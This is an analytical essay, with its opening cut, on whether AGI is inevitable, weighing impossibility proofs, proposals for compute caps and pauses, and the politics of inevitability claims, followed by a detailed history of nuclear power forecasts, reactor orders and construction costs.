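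4. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, it almost certainly wouldn't. So the method would solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts step 2.
5. Therefore no efficient method for the engineer's task exists.

Results like Hirahara's depend on unproven assumptions about computation, but this is a small weakness because most computer scientists believe those assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys". They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, but argue that nobody can call it inevitable without a feasible procedure for finding it.

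The problem is in step 3, where *D* changes meaning, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *D* is the distribution of human behavior when van Rooij and colleagues describe the engineer's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. A method might learn human behavior very well and still fail on the puzzle's strings, which have nothing to do with people. So the proof shows that no efficient method can learn *everything*, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

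Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A neural network learned to label them in 2012. Yet if one replaces "human behavior" in the proof with "the labels on ImageNet photographs", every step still holds, and it seems to follow that no computer can feasibly learn to label them. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

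Human behavior also has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. The distributions known to be ones that no learner can learn are quite different. In some, a cryptographic function scrambles each input so thoroughly that nobody can work backward from the results. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is similarly hard to learn.

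A better proof would also have to account for the learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but the network that succeeded on ImageNet only had to work on pictures, and its design suited them. A learner suited to human behavior might similarly succeed where a blind search would take impractically long.

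A defender of the proof could try to repair it by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some parts of human behavior are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning gets easier if the training data include what they write down. Without it, the problem may be impossible but also uninteresting, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behavior, and his objection leaves that question open.

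The theorem also uses a different test from the one that matters for AGI. The engineer's program succeeds by doing something that a person might do, whereas AGI has to do the task well. A machine that found a correct proof no human would have thought of would fail the engineer's test, even though it had done the task well. So even a repaired theorem might show only that AGI won't be much like humans.

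Guerzhoy also argues against stronger claims of impossibility. A physical process produced people on Earth, so if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is persuasive against the view that human-level ability is out of reach for physical processes in general. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution produced people without learning from examples of human behavior. Evolution also took billions of years, so the argument doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon.

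### Abilities that were supposed to be out of reach

Predictions that machines will never have a particular ability have fared poorly in the past couple of years. In early 2024, Aguirre could still write that no general-purpose AI system was able to reason carefully and reliably through many formal steps by itself. By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

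This bears on the popular claim that AI only remixes what people have already written. AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, cites the political scientist Henry Farrell and others for the view that AI can't really create. A defender of that view can say that a new proof recombines known techniques, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians. If remixing can settle a famous open problem, an AI that can only remix is not very limited.

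The same organization cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the recent results, but they may still be right. However, the question covered only scaling up current approaches, and developers have been changing their methods as well as scaling up.

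However, the remaining barriers may not all fall. Aguirre observes that people can probably train a machine to do any task they can specify precisely, for example with a score that a computer can calculate. Mathematics is close to ideal for this because a computer can check each step of a proof. Nobody can score a year of managing a hospital as precisely. The recent results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that machines can't reason, but weaker evidence that they will soon do every job that requires reasoning.

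### Deciding not to build it

Most people who say humanity can choose whether to build AGI accept that it is, or at least may be, feasible. Garrison Lovely argues in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that people have much more control over the timing than the industry admits. Enough computing power to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, existed more than a decade before anyone used it to train such a model, because nobody knew whether it was worth doing. Barnett and colleagues found a gap of only about two years for GPT-4. How long people take to build a system once they have the computing power seems to depend a lot on whether they already expect it to work.

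Lovely also uses Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project against him. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it wrongly believed that Germany was ahead, and the historian Philip Zelikow questions when, "or possibly even if", anyone would have built one otherwise. It seems more likely than Zelikow suggests that someone would eventually have built one, since physicists in several countries already suspected that a bomb was possible, but it might well have taken much longer.

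Lovely wants governments to act, because they care about employment and social stability as well as profit. They could make cloud computing companies halt any large training run that broke safety rules. The requirement could be limited to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run. Governments would also negotiate treaties to share the benefits of advanced AI, so that countries had less reason to race. He concedes that if humanity survives for many millennia, nobody can rule out that it will eventually build AGI. But he disagrees with people who say that AGI is coming soon and that resistance is useless.

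In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) uses a more demanding definition of AGI: a system that matches the smartest people in essentially every field, pursues goals for more than a month, runs at least five times as fast as a person and costs less. He wants governments and companies to agree now on which warning signs would trigger a worldwide pause later, since he doesn't think an immediate pause on all advanced AI is feasible, or quite justified yet. Meanwhile, developers would build systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or any two of these, but never all three. He admits he doesn't know how to stop enough people from choosing otherwise.

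The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Sharpe that the US and Chinese governments could both restrain their own companies if they took the danger seriously. He worries that a pause by the United States alone would let China catch up, and that the closer race would leave less time for safety when it mattered most. Another commenter answered that China might slow down too, since it has been copying the leader. Shulman expects that it would slow somewhat, but not enough. His objection is a good reason to want a joint agreement, and it doesn't show that one is unachievable.

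Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, replied that AI companies keep going because they disagree with their critics about how large the danger is, not because they are trapped in a race that they would all prefer to stop. He argues that each company already has a strong reason to care about the danger, since an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. If so, good enough evidence of danger would make them stop, which is hard to reconcile with his own essay calling the future of AI already written. He could answer that the evidence will never be that bad, but that is a prediction about safety rather than about the course of technology.

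Aguirre has the most detailed plan. He wants a worldwide cap on the total computation used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast it can run. Developers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers like 3.14. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ of them, and he suggests a cap in that region. He would proceed in stages:

1. The US government asks every company that operates in the United States or uses American chips to stop training runs above the cap.
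2. Within about a year, it requires developers to register any run larger than a hundredth of the cap. Chipmakers build in controls, so that large clusters of AI chips need regular permission from a remote custodian to keep working.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips sign an agreement and set up a United Nations agency. They refuse to sell the best chips to countries that stay out.
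4. The agency monitors the chips directly and sets legally binding limits. It can lower the cap if algorithms improve, or raise it if somebody proves that larger systems are safe.

The plan is practical mainly because so few companies are involved. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of those chips.

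Aguirre proposed this in February 2024, however, and developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4. A cap can remain possible, but it gets harder to adopt every year. A government adopting the plan today would have to choose a higher cap, which is less safe by Aguirre's standards, or take away systems that people already use, which would be much less popular.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

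If people can choose whether to build AGI, telling them it is inevitable may affect what they choose. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this is largely why people make the claim. His article *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In passages quoted by Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he says that once the public accepts this, it stops asking whether anyone should build such a machine and hands the decision to a small group of technologists.

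The AI Now Institute similarly argues that talk of AGI puts a "veneer of inevitability" on decisions about AI. People say that if one company doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse not to regulate. The promise of AGI also helps companies raise money and justify harms. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has dismissed concerns about data centers' effect on the climate, arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change.

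The claim that AGI is inevitable may be true even if some of those making it stand to profit from people believing it. Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that nobody would stop superhuman AI, was a professor and novelist with no AI company to promote. Lovely goes too far when he writes that people who call AGI inevitable are really saying that the popular will shouldn't matter. Some of them dread AGI and think it will be built against the public's wishes. The argument from competition has to be judged on its merits, whoever makes it.

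O'Sullivan is more persuasive when, like Fisher and Severini, he argues that belief in AGI can help produce it. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies they think are building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Each response makes AGI more likely, and the progress that follows seems to confirm the original forecast.

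The two rival countries that fear AGI show how strong this effect could be. Each holds back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too. Suppose that at first each puts the chance at 80%, so neither builds AGI. Then a famous executive persuades both governments that AGI is inevitable, and each becomes only 50% sure that the other will hold back. Now both race to build it. The technology and the danger are the same as before, but the prediction has come true because both governments believed it.

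The opposite belief can work the same way. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Sharpe that advocates make a moratorium less realistic when they call it unrealistic. This makes it harder to judge whether AGI is inevitable in the strict sense, because which choices are realistic depends partly on what people think is realistic. A forecaster can't just measure what is realistic from outside, as she would the supply of chips.

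Confidence can help raise money for an attempt to build AGI, but it can't make a bad method work. In the 1980s the US government spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. The government hoped for military uses and worried about Japan, much as it now worries about China. The AI Now Institute calls the program a universally acknowledged failure.

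### Whether a ban would need a police state

A common objection to banning AGI is that the ban would eventually require tyranny. Research could move to countries with looser rules, and better algorithms might one day let someone build AGI on a personal computer. Barnett has argued that an indefinite pause would then probably need a worldwide police state, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose has warned that a world government strong enough to enforce such a pause could become permanently tyrannical. If they are right, few governments would choose a ban, and refusing to build AGI would hardly be realistic.

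Aguirre's figures show why this is a serious worry. A top gaming graphics card of the time would have needed about 1,000 years to do the computation that trained GPT-4. But he cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that continued for ten years, training a system like GPT-4 would take about 9,500 times less computation. The same card could then do it in about five weeks, ignoring limits on its memory. Inspectors would have to worry about home computers as well as a few data centers.

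Jeffrey Heninger replies in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that algorithms don't improve by themselves. He expects progress to slow dramatically under a long ban, as money and talented people move to other industries. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.2 each year instead of 2.5, the card would still need about 160 years after a decade of progress. But nobody knows how much progress would slow, and some researchers would keep working on algorithms for permitted kinds of AI, which might help with AGI too.

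Heninger argues more broadly that societies have stopped progress in particular industries without becoming dystopias. In the United States, regulation made nuclear reactors uneconomical, and ordinary life continued. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would go decades without completing a newly planned reactor. That person might have expected a war or an Orwellian government. Heninger also thinks innovation usually depends on a few cities with the right people, money and laws, and that when regulators crush one of these clusters, it rarely just moves abroad.

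He also says that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping it from spreading, which fits Barnett and colleagues' examples of smuggled machinery and encryption software. But as Heninger acknowledges, once somebody builds AGI, people could copy it like any other software.

He accepts that AI differs from most technologies in other ways, since researchers can work from anywhere and the winner might gain a huge economic advantage. But governments can't be sure of that advantage beforehand. He suggests that, to a politician, the promises made for AGI look much like the hype about any other technology. This argument was more convincing in 2023, when he wrote it, than it is now that AI is solving famous problems and earning its developers billions of dollars.

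Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they first appear to. Most of Heninger's precedents lasted about 50 years, and he thinks they are useful evidence about a 100-year pause. Barnett concedes that ordinary regulation, if it grew stricter over time, might hold AI back for 50 years, but he doubts it could do so for 1,000. Heninger answers that any institution meant to last that long, including a police state, has to persuade each new generation to keep it. That is a good reason to doubt that a police state would work better than ordinary regulation, but little reason to expect either to last 1,000 years.

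## Nuclear power: what was forecast and what was built

Nuclear power is a good test of confident predictions about technology because its forecasters published numbers. In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, forecast that reactors would produce more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. Their share never exceeded 17.5%, and it is now less than 10%. The forecast of nuclear power's share was wrong, but the technology did spread, and reactors now run in more than thirty countries.

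### "Too cheap to meter"

In the most famous prediction about nuclear power, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers in New York on September 16, 1954, that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". No commercial nuclear plant was in service at the time, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The first one, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began sending power to the grid in December 1957.

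Strauss didn't say what would produce this electricity, but he almost certainly meant fission, which splits heavy atoms and drives every commercial reactor. Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and still powers no grid. The government's fusion program was secret in 1954, so he could not have mentioned it. But Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss's papers contain no evidence for this theory. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

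However, he told the science writers that a government body should not make predictions, but that he would make some as a private person. A New York Times reporter spread the phrase, and the electricity industry disliked it. The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would have to pay for the power stations and the wires.

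"Too cheap to meter" is poor evidence that experts were overconfident about nuclear power, since many of them rejected that prediction at the time. The forecasts of the 1970s are much better evidence.

### The forecasts of the 1970s

By then nuclear power was a real industry, and forecasters could work from its past growth. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, published in the IAEA's bulletin, Goodman and Krymm measured nuclear power by its capacity, the most electricity that reactors can supply at one time. Capacity is usually given in gigawatts-electric (GWe). One GWe is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large reactor. The world had 7 GWe in 1965, and Goodman and Krymm expected it to have 92 GWe by the end of 1975, which is growth of 29% a year.

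Forecasters' case for further growth in nuclear power began with demand for electricity. Before the oil crisis of 1973–74, they firmly believed that electricity use would keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century, which would multiply it five to seven times in 25 years. Coal, oil and gas could not meet rising demand forever. Goodman and Krymm calculated that if total energy use grew by 4% a year, fossil fuels would run out in about 50 years on a low estimate of resources and about 100 years on a high one.

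Then the price of crude oil quadrupled in less than three months. Goodman and Krymm estimated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if uranium ore tripled in price, while fuel oil cost 1.6 cents. A station running at 65% of its capacity produces about 5,700 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of capacity, so a nuclear station would save about $70 per kilowatt every year. Reactors cost more to build than oil-fired stations, but the fuel savings would cover the difference within three or four years.

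On cost alone, most industrial countries should have built only reactors for new round-the-clock supply from 1980 onward, until nuclear power produced over 80% of their electricity. Goodman and Krymm didn't forecast this, because they knew that reactors were hard to finance when interest rates were high and that licensing disputes and public opposition could cause delays. Their main forecast, the "reference case", was 3,600 GWe of nuclear capacity in 2000. They also calculated a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GWe, which assumed that every obstacle peculiar to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. In 1974 the AEC had forecast 2,450 to 3,950 GWe for the world, including 850 to 1,400 GWe in the United States.

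The reference case was more cautious than it looks today. It required growth of 15.8% a year, only about half the rate of the previous decade. Goodman and Krymm also had good reason to be careful, because they had collected earlier forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980:

| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (GWe) | Compared with about 50 GWe |
|---|---|---|
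| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 times |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.5 times |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.9 times |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.9 times |
| 1970 | 150 | 3.0 times |
| 1971 | 151 | 3.0 times |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.6 times |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 times |

The actual figure was about 50 GWe. *Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 IAEA article by Krymm and Charpentier, gives American capacity as 49.7 GWe at the start of 1979. Capacity barely grew over the next two years.

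The oldest forecast was the most accurate, even though it was made 18 years ahead. Forecasters in 1971 were predicting only half as far ahead and were wrong by a factor of three. They had probably been following reactor orders. Krymm and Charpentier's figures show that utilities around the world ordered 14 reactors in 1965 and 33 in 1967, just when the American forecasts jumped. For several years, newer information made the forecasts worse because it came from a boom that didn't last.

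Goodman and Krymm discussed these uncertainties at length, then contrasted them with "the certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role" in the world's energy supply. They saw a good case for expecting reactors to produce more than half of the world's electricity by the turn of the century, despite any delays and setbacks.

Five years later the IAEA's forecast for 2000 had fallen to between 1,030 and 1,650 GWe, or 26–35% of electricity. A little under half of the cut came from expecting people to use less electricity overall, and the rest came from a smaller expected share for nuclear power. The 1975 reference case implied that the world's power stations would have a total capacity of roughly 9,000 GWe in 2000, about five times the 1978 total. By 1980 Krymm and Charpentier expected 5,230 to 6,200 GWe.

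Even the new forecast required nuclear capacity to grow by 11–13% a year, although utilities had ordered only 9 reactors in 1978, down from 52 in 1974. Krymm and Charpentier thought the economics and the safety record were still good, so they blamed the slump on "human and political factors" and hoped for more rationality. They also based their long-range figures on what governments said they intended to build. Adding up national plans is a reasonable way to forecast if governments carry them out, but many of them didn't.

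### A tenfold error

At the end of 2000 the world had about 350 GWe of nuclear capacity.

| Forecast | World capacity in 2000 (GWe) | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 7–11 times |
| IAEA reference case, 1975 | 3,600 | 10 times |
| IAEA hypothetical maximum, 1975 | 5,300 | 15 times |
| IAEA, 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 3–5 times |

To go from 92 GWe to 3,600 GWe in 25 years, capacity would have had to grow each year by

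(3,600/92)^(1/25) − 1 = 15.8%.

It actually grew by about

(350/92)^(1/25) − 1 = 5.5%.

The 92 GWe was itself an expectation, so if the true figure for 1975 was lower, growth was slightly faster than this.

If a forecast overestimates annual growth by ten percentage points, it will be about 10% too high after one year, about 60% too high after five years, and ten times too high after 25. Anyone who extrapolates exponential growth over decades runs this risk, because a modest error in the rate compounds into a very large error in the result.

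The AEC and the IAEA both published ranges because they knew they might be wrong. But the outcome fell outside every range, and even the lowest figure in the 1980 forecast was about three times too high. The forecasts of nuclear power's share of electricity were closer, because the world also used much less electricity than the forecasters expected. Goodman and Krymm's "more than half" was about three times too high.

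### Nuclear power did arrive

Nuclear power became a working technology that dozens of countries adopted, unlike some other predicted technologies, such as jetpacks for commuting. In 1955 the world had two power reactors, with a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts. Today's capacity is about 50,000 times larger. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (2,702 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), an industry publication.

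In France, nuclear power also displaced most of the alternatives. It supplied about 10% of the country's electricity in the year to June 1978 and 66.8% in 2024, the highest share in the world, according to *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), a survey by the German nuclear safety organization GRS. Slovakia's share was 61.9%. The forecast that reactors would produce more than half of all electricity came true in these countries, though not worldwide.

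Goodman and Krymm named France and Japan as countries likely to meet the conditions of their maximum case. They were roughly right about France. Japan built a large fleet too, but 19 of its reactors have been shut since the Fukushima accident of 2011. A country can also give up nuclear power altogether while its reactors still work. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025.

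So the forecast was wrong about scale. This is evidence against the argument that AGI will take over most work by a given year because its economic advantage is so large. Goodman and Krymm thought a nuclear station would repay its extra cost within four years, and their forecast was still wrong by a factor of ten. When they made it, about 200 power reactors were running or about to start, so they only had to predict how many more would follow. Forecasting the spread of AGI is harder because it also requires predicting when somebody will invent it.

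### How much nuclear power there is now

The IAEA counted 413 reactors with a combined capacity of 377 GWe at the end of 2025 (Hunt, 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). If the world had 350 GWe in 2000, capacity has since grown by only about 0.3% a year.

Other organizations give different totals, mainly because they treat idle reactors differently:

| Organization | Reactors | Capacity (GWe) |
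|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Industry Status Report | 404 | 369 |
| IAEA | 413 | 377 |
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | not given | 420 |
| World Nuclear Association | not given | 423 |

The IAEA has a separate category, "suspended operation", for reactors that their owners have shut for a long time but not closed permanently. It holds 23 reactors, 19 in Japan and 4 in India, which the IAEA leaves out of its total of 413. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey that critics of nuclear power often cite, also leaves out idle reactors but makes its own judgment about which ones qualify. The survey's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* subtracts every reactor in "Long-Term Outage", a category that two more reactors entered in 2025. The IAEA relies on governments to report their own data, which GRS says can cause delays and discrepancies.

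The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) doesn't explain how the agency reached 420 GWe, but the figure probably includes the suspended reactors. These had a capacity of 19.7 GWe at the end of 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. Adding them to the IAEA's total gives about 397 GWe, which is still 23 GWe below the IEA's figure.

The rest of the gap is probably the difference between gross and net capacity. Gross capacity is everything a plant's generator can produce, and net capacity is what remains for the grid after the plant has run its own equipment (World Nuclear Association, *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals*). If plants use about 6% of what they generate, 397 GWe net is roughly 420 GWe gross. The association uses gross figures in its projections, and its report's figure of 423 GWe, cited in World Nuclear News' *Fresh record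 set for nuclear generation in 2025*, is close to the IEA's total.

Nuclear power has lost ground to other sources. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and was 8.4% in 2025 according to the IAEA, or 9.0% according to the Status Report. The share fell by about half even as output reached a record, because total electricity use grew much faster. In 2025 nuclear generation rose by 1% and all generation by 2.7%.

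Although the total has been stable, its distribution between countries has changed greatly. Green (2026), in *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, reports that China has added around 50 reactors over the past 20 years while the rest of the world has lost about the same number. Green campaigns against nuclear power and expects another 25 years of stagnation. He notes that the world added 180 times as much solar and wind capacity as nuclear capacity in 2025. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since reactors run at about 84% of capacity on average and solar panels produce nothing at night, but the difference is still very large.

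### The forecasts are rising again

The IAEA now publishes a low and a high projection every year. IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) says that the low case assumes current trends in markets, technology and resources will continue. The high case adds governments' intentions to expand nuclear power. In 2020 even stagnation was within the range, as Nuclear News' *IAEA* (2020) reported, but the agency has raised its figures a great deal since then:

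| Year of projection | Low case for 2050 (GWe) | High case for 2050 (GWe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 363 | 715 |
| 2025 | 561 | 992 |
| 2026 | 641 | 1,045 |

Capacity stayed roughly flat over those years, but the outlook for demand and policy changed. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN General Assembly that the projections had "shifted dramatically upward". In Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026), he attributes the expected growth partly to data centers for AI.

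The IAEA's 2026 forecast, the first to include 2060, puts nuclear capacity that year at 696 to 1,284 GWe. Even the high case requires growth of only about 3.6% a year, far less than the 15.8% in the 1975 forecast. But many old reactors will close by then, so countries would have to build 521 GWe of new capacity in the low case and 1,017 GWe in the high case, or about 15 and 29 GWe a year over 35 years. The world added 3 GWe in 2025. Reactors with another 78 GWe are under construction, half of that in China, so the pace should pick up. Still, the high case would require countries to build at close to the record rate of the 1980s for the whole period.

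The IAEA's recent projections have been more accurate than those it made in the 1970s. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that nuclear development over the previous decade stayed within the range the IAEA had projected. That is some reason to take the new projections seriously, but a wide range is easier to stay within, and the high case in 2020 was almost twice the low case.

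Like the old projections, the new ones rely partly on a kind of reactor that has hardly been built. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm forecast 2,910 GWe of nuclear capacity for 2000 outside the Soviet bloc and other centrally planned economies. They expected 856 GWe of this, or 29%, to come from fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use. Hardly any existed then, and only a handful are running today. In the IAEA's latest high case, 28% of the new capacity comes from small modular reactors. These produce up to 300 megawatts each, and manufacturers hope to make them largely in factories. China operates one on land and Russia has a floating plant. The high case would need about 950 of them by 2060.

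## Why nuclear power stalled

The lesson of nuclear power for AGI depends on why reactors fell far short of the forecasts. If voters and governments chose to do without them, societies can turn down a valuable technology. If reactors cost too much, or the extra electricity wasn't needed, the history mainly shows that forecasts can be badly wrong. People usually blame the accident at Three Mile Island, slower growth in electricity use, rising construction costs or regulation. These causes are hard to separate because some made others worse.

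### Orders fell before the accident

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Ted Nordhaus writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs then soared at the American plants under construction, which made up about a third of the country's fleet, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also argue that the accident halted the fleet's growth.

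The dates don't fit this story very well, because orders were already falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Krymm and Charpentier counted worldwide reactor orders of 53 GWe in 1974, 32 in 1975, 14 in 1977 and under 12 in 1978. American utilities placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

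So the accident can't have started the slump, but it may have helped make it permanent. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) measured how much steel and concrete workers on American nuclear sites installed per hour, and found that the rate dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. Without the accident, utilities might have started ordering reactors again once the economy recovered, though they had other reasons not to.

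### Too many power stations

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, Americans used roughly 7% more electricity each year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3% a year. Utilities had to order reactors many years before they needed them. At 7% a year, demand nearly doubles in a decade, but at 3% it grows by only about a third, so a utility that had planned for the faster rate would need just over a third of the new capacity it expected.

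Many utilities kept building anyway, hoping that fast growth would return. They normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. Koomey and Hultman found that this margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. Few people in the industry saw the glut coming. *What happened to the nuclear plant program in 1975*, published in the magazine Power Engineering in 1976, still warned that postponed plants might cause a shortage in the early 1980s.

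Borrowing also became more expensive. American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was especially bad for reactors because their owners pay for construction for years before selling any electricity. A 1978 law also let independent companies compete to supply power. Their investors bore the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had been able to pass on to customers.

The oil crisis made nuclear power more attractive compared with oil, but it also reduced the need for new power stations. Krymm and Charpentier, who blamed politics for the slump, argued that large reactors still produced cheaper electricity than stations burning imported oil and, in most industrial countries, than coal stations. But a utility with far more capacity than it needs has little reason to build anything, however cheap the electricity.

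Slower growth in electricity demand best explains when nuclear power stalled. It isn't the whole explanation, because a country could still build reactors to replace old power stations, as France did. It also doesn't explain why American utilities chose other kinds of power plant when they later needed more capacity.

### How costs fell and then rose

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. Economists measure this with the *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If *x* is the total built so far and *C*(*x*) is the cost of the next unit, the usual model is

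*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) × *x*^(−*b*),

which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−*b*).

Suppose reactors cost $5,000 per kilowatt when the world has built 1 GWe, and the learning rate is 20%, so *b* is about 0.32. The cost falls to $4,000 at 2 GWe, $3,200 at 4 GWe and $2,560 at 8 GWe. With a learning rate of −20%, the cost would rise to $6,000, $7,200 and $8,640 at those same capacities.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

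Peter Lang, a researcher at the Australian National University, calculated learning rates from the same data in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (2017). He found that costs fell at first in all six countries that started building early, then began to rise in the United States in the late 1960s and in the other five a few years later.

| Country | Before the reversal | After the reversal | After, counting only the country's own reactors |
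|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | −102% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | −20% |
| France | 34% | −28% | −10% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% | −62% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | −35% |
| India | 7% | −54% | −8% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 33% | 12% |

The rates in the first two columns are per doubling of the world's cumulative capacity. A rate of −94% means that American costs nearly doubled each time the world's total doubled. India's costs rose by 54% per doubling of the world's capacity, but its own capacity doubled many more times than the world's did, so its costs rose by only 8% per doubling of its own.

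Lang estimated that if the early trend had continued, an American reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt, about a tenth of the actual $3,881. His trend implies that the cost was roughly $1,000 when it stopped falling and began to rise. The tenfold gap therefore combines an actual increase, roughly fourfold, with a further fall of about two-thirds that Lang assumes would have happened.

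The further fall, to $349 per kilowatt, is hard to believe. A coal-fired station also needs a boiler, a steam turbine and a generator, and it costs $2,900 per kilowatt or more, according to figures collected in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). A reactor is much more complicated, but at $349 it would cost about an eighth as much.

Still, Lang's calculation suggests that the IAEA's 1975 forecast would have been far too high even if nothing had disrupted the industry. In one scenario, he assumes that construction kept accelerating as it had from 1960 to 1976. The world would then have had 1,152 GWe of nuclear power in 2000, less than a third of the 3,600 GWe in the IAEA's reference case.

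### Doubts about the cost data

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had studied American and French costs, rejected Lovering and colleagues' conclusion in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016). Their first objection was that overnight costs leave out interest. If a builder borrows at 10% a year and spends the money evenly over the project, interest adds about 30% to the overnight cost when construction takes five years and about 93% when it takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore omit much of the expense caused by delays, which were long at American plants.

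They also doubted some of the data. The French figures came from a national audit that put construction at €73 billion. Adding the engineering, labor and other expenses that the auditors left out brings the total to €83 billion, and interest brings it to €106 billion. South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. South Korea was also the only country in the study where costs had clearly fallen since the 1970s.

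The most important objection here from Koomey and colleagues is that the early American data don't show what a large reactor cost to build in the 1970s. Some of the first reactors were small demonstration plants, and manufacturers sold others between 1964 and 1967 under "turnkey" contracts, which promised a finished plant at an agreed price. If Koomey and colleagues are right, the early learning rates are unreliable, and so is any claim about how far costs rose from that low starting point.

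This criticism weakens the case that regulation ended a golden age, but it doesn't show that reactors must always become more expensive. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs in China had halved since 2000. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* reports that most of that fall came in the 2000s and that costs then stayed stable through the 2010s.

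### Where the American money went

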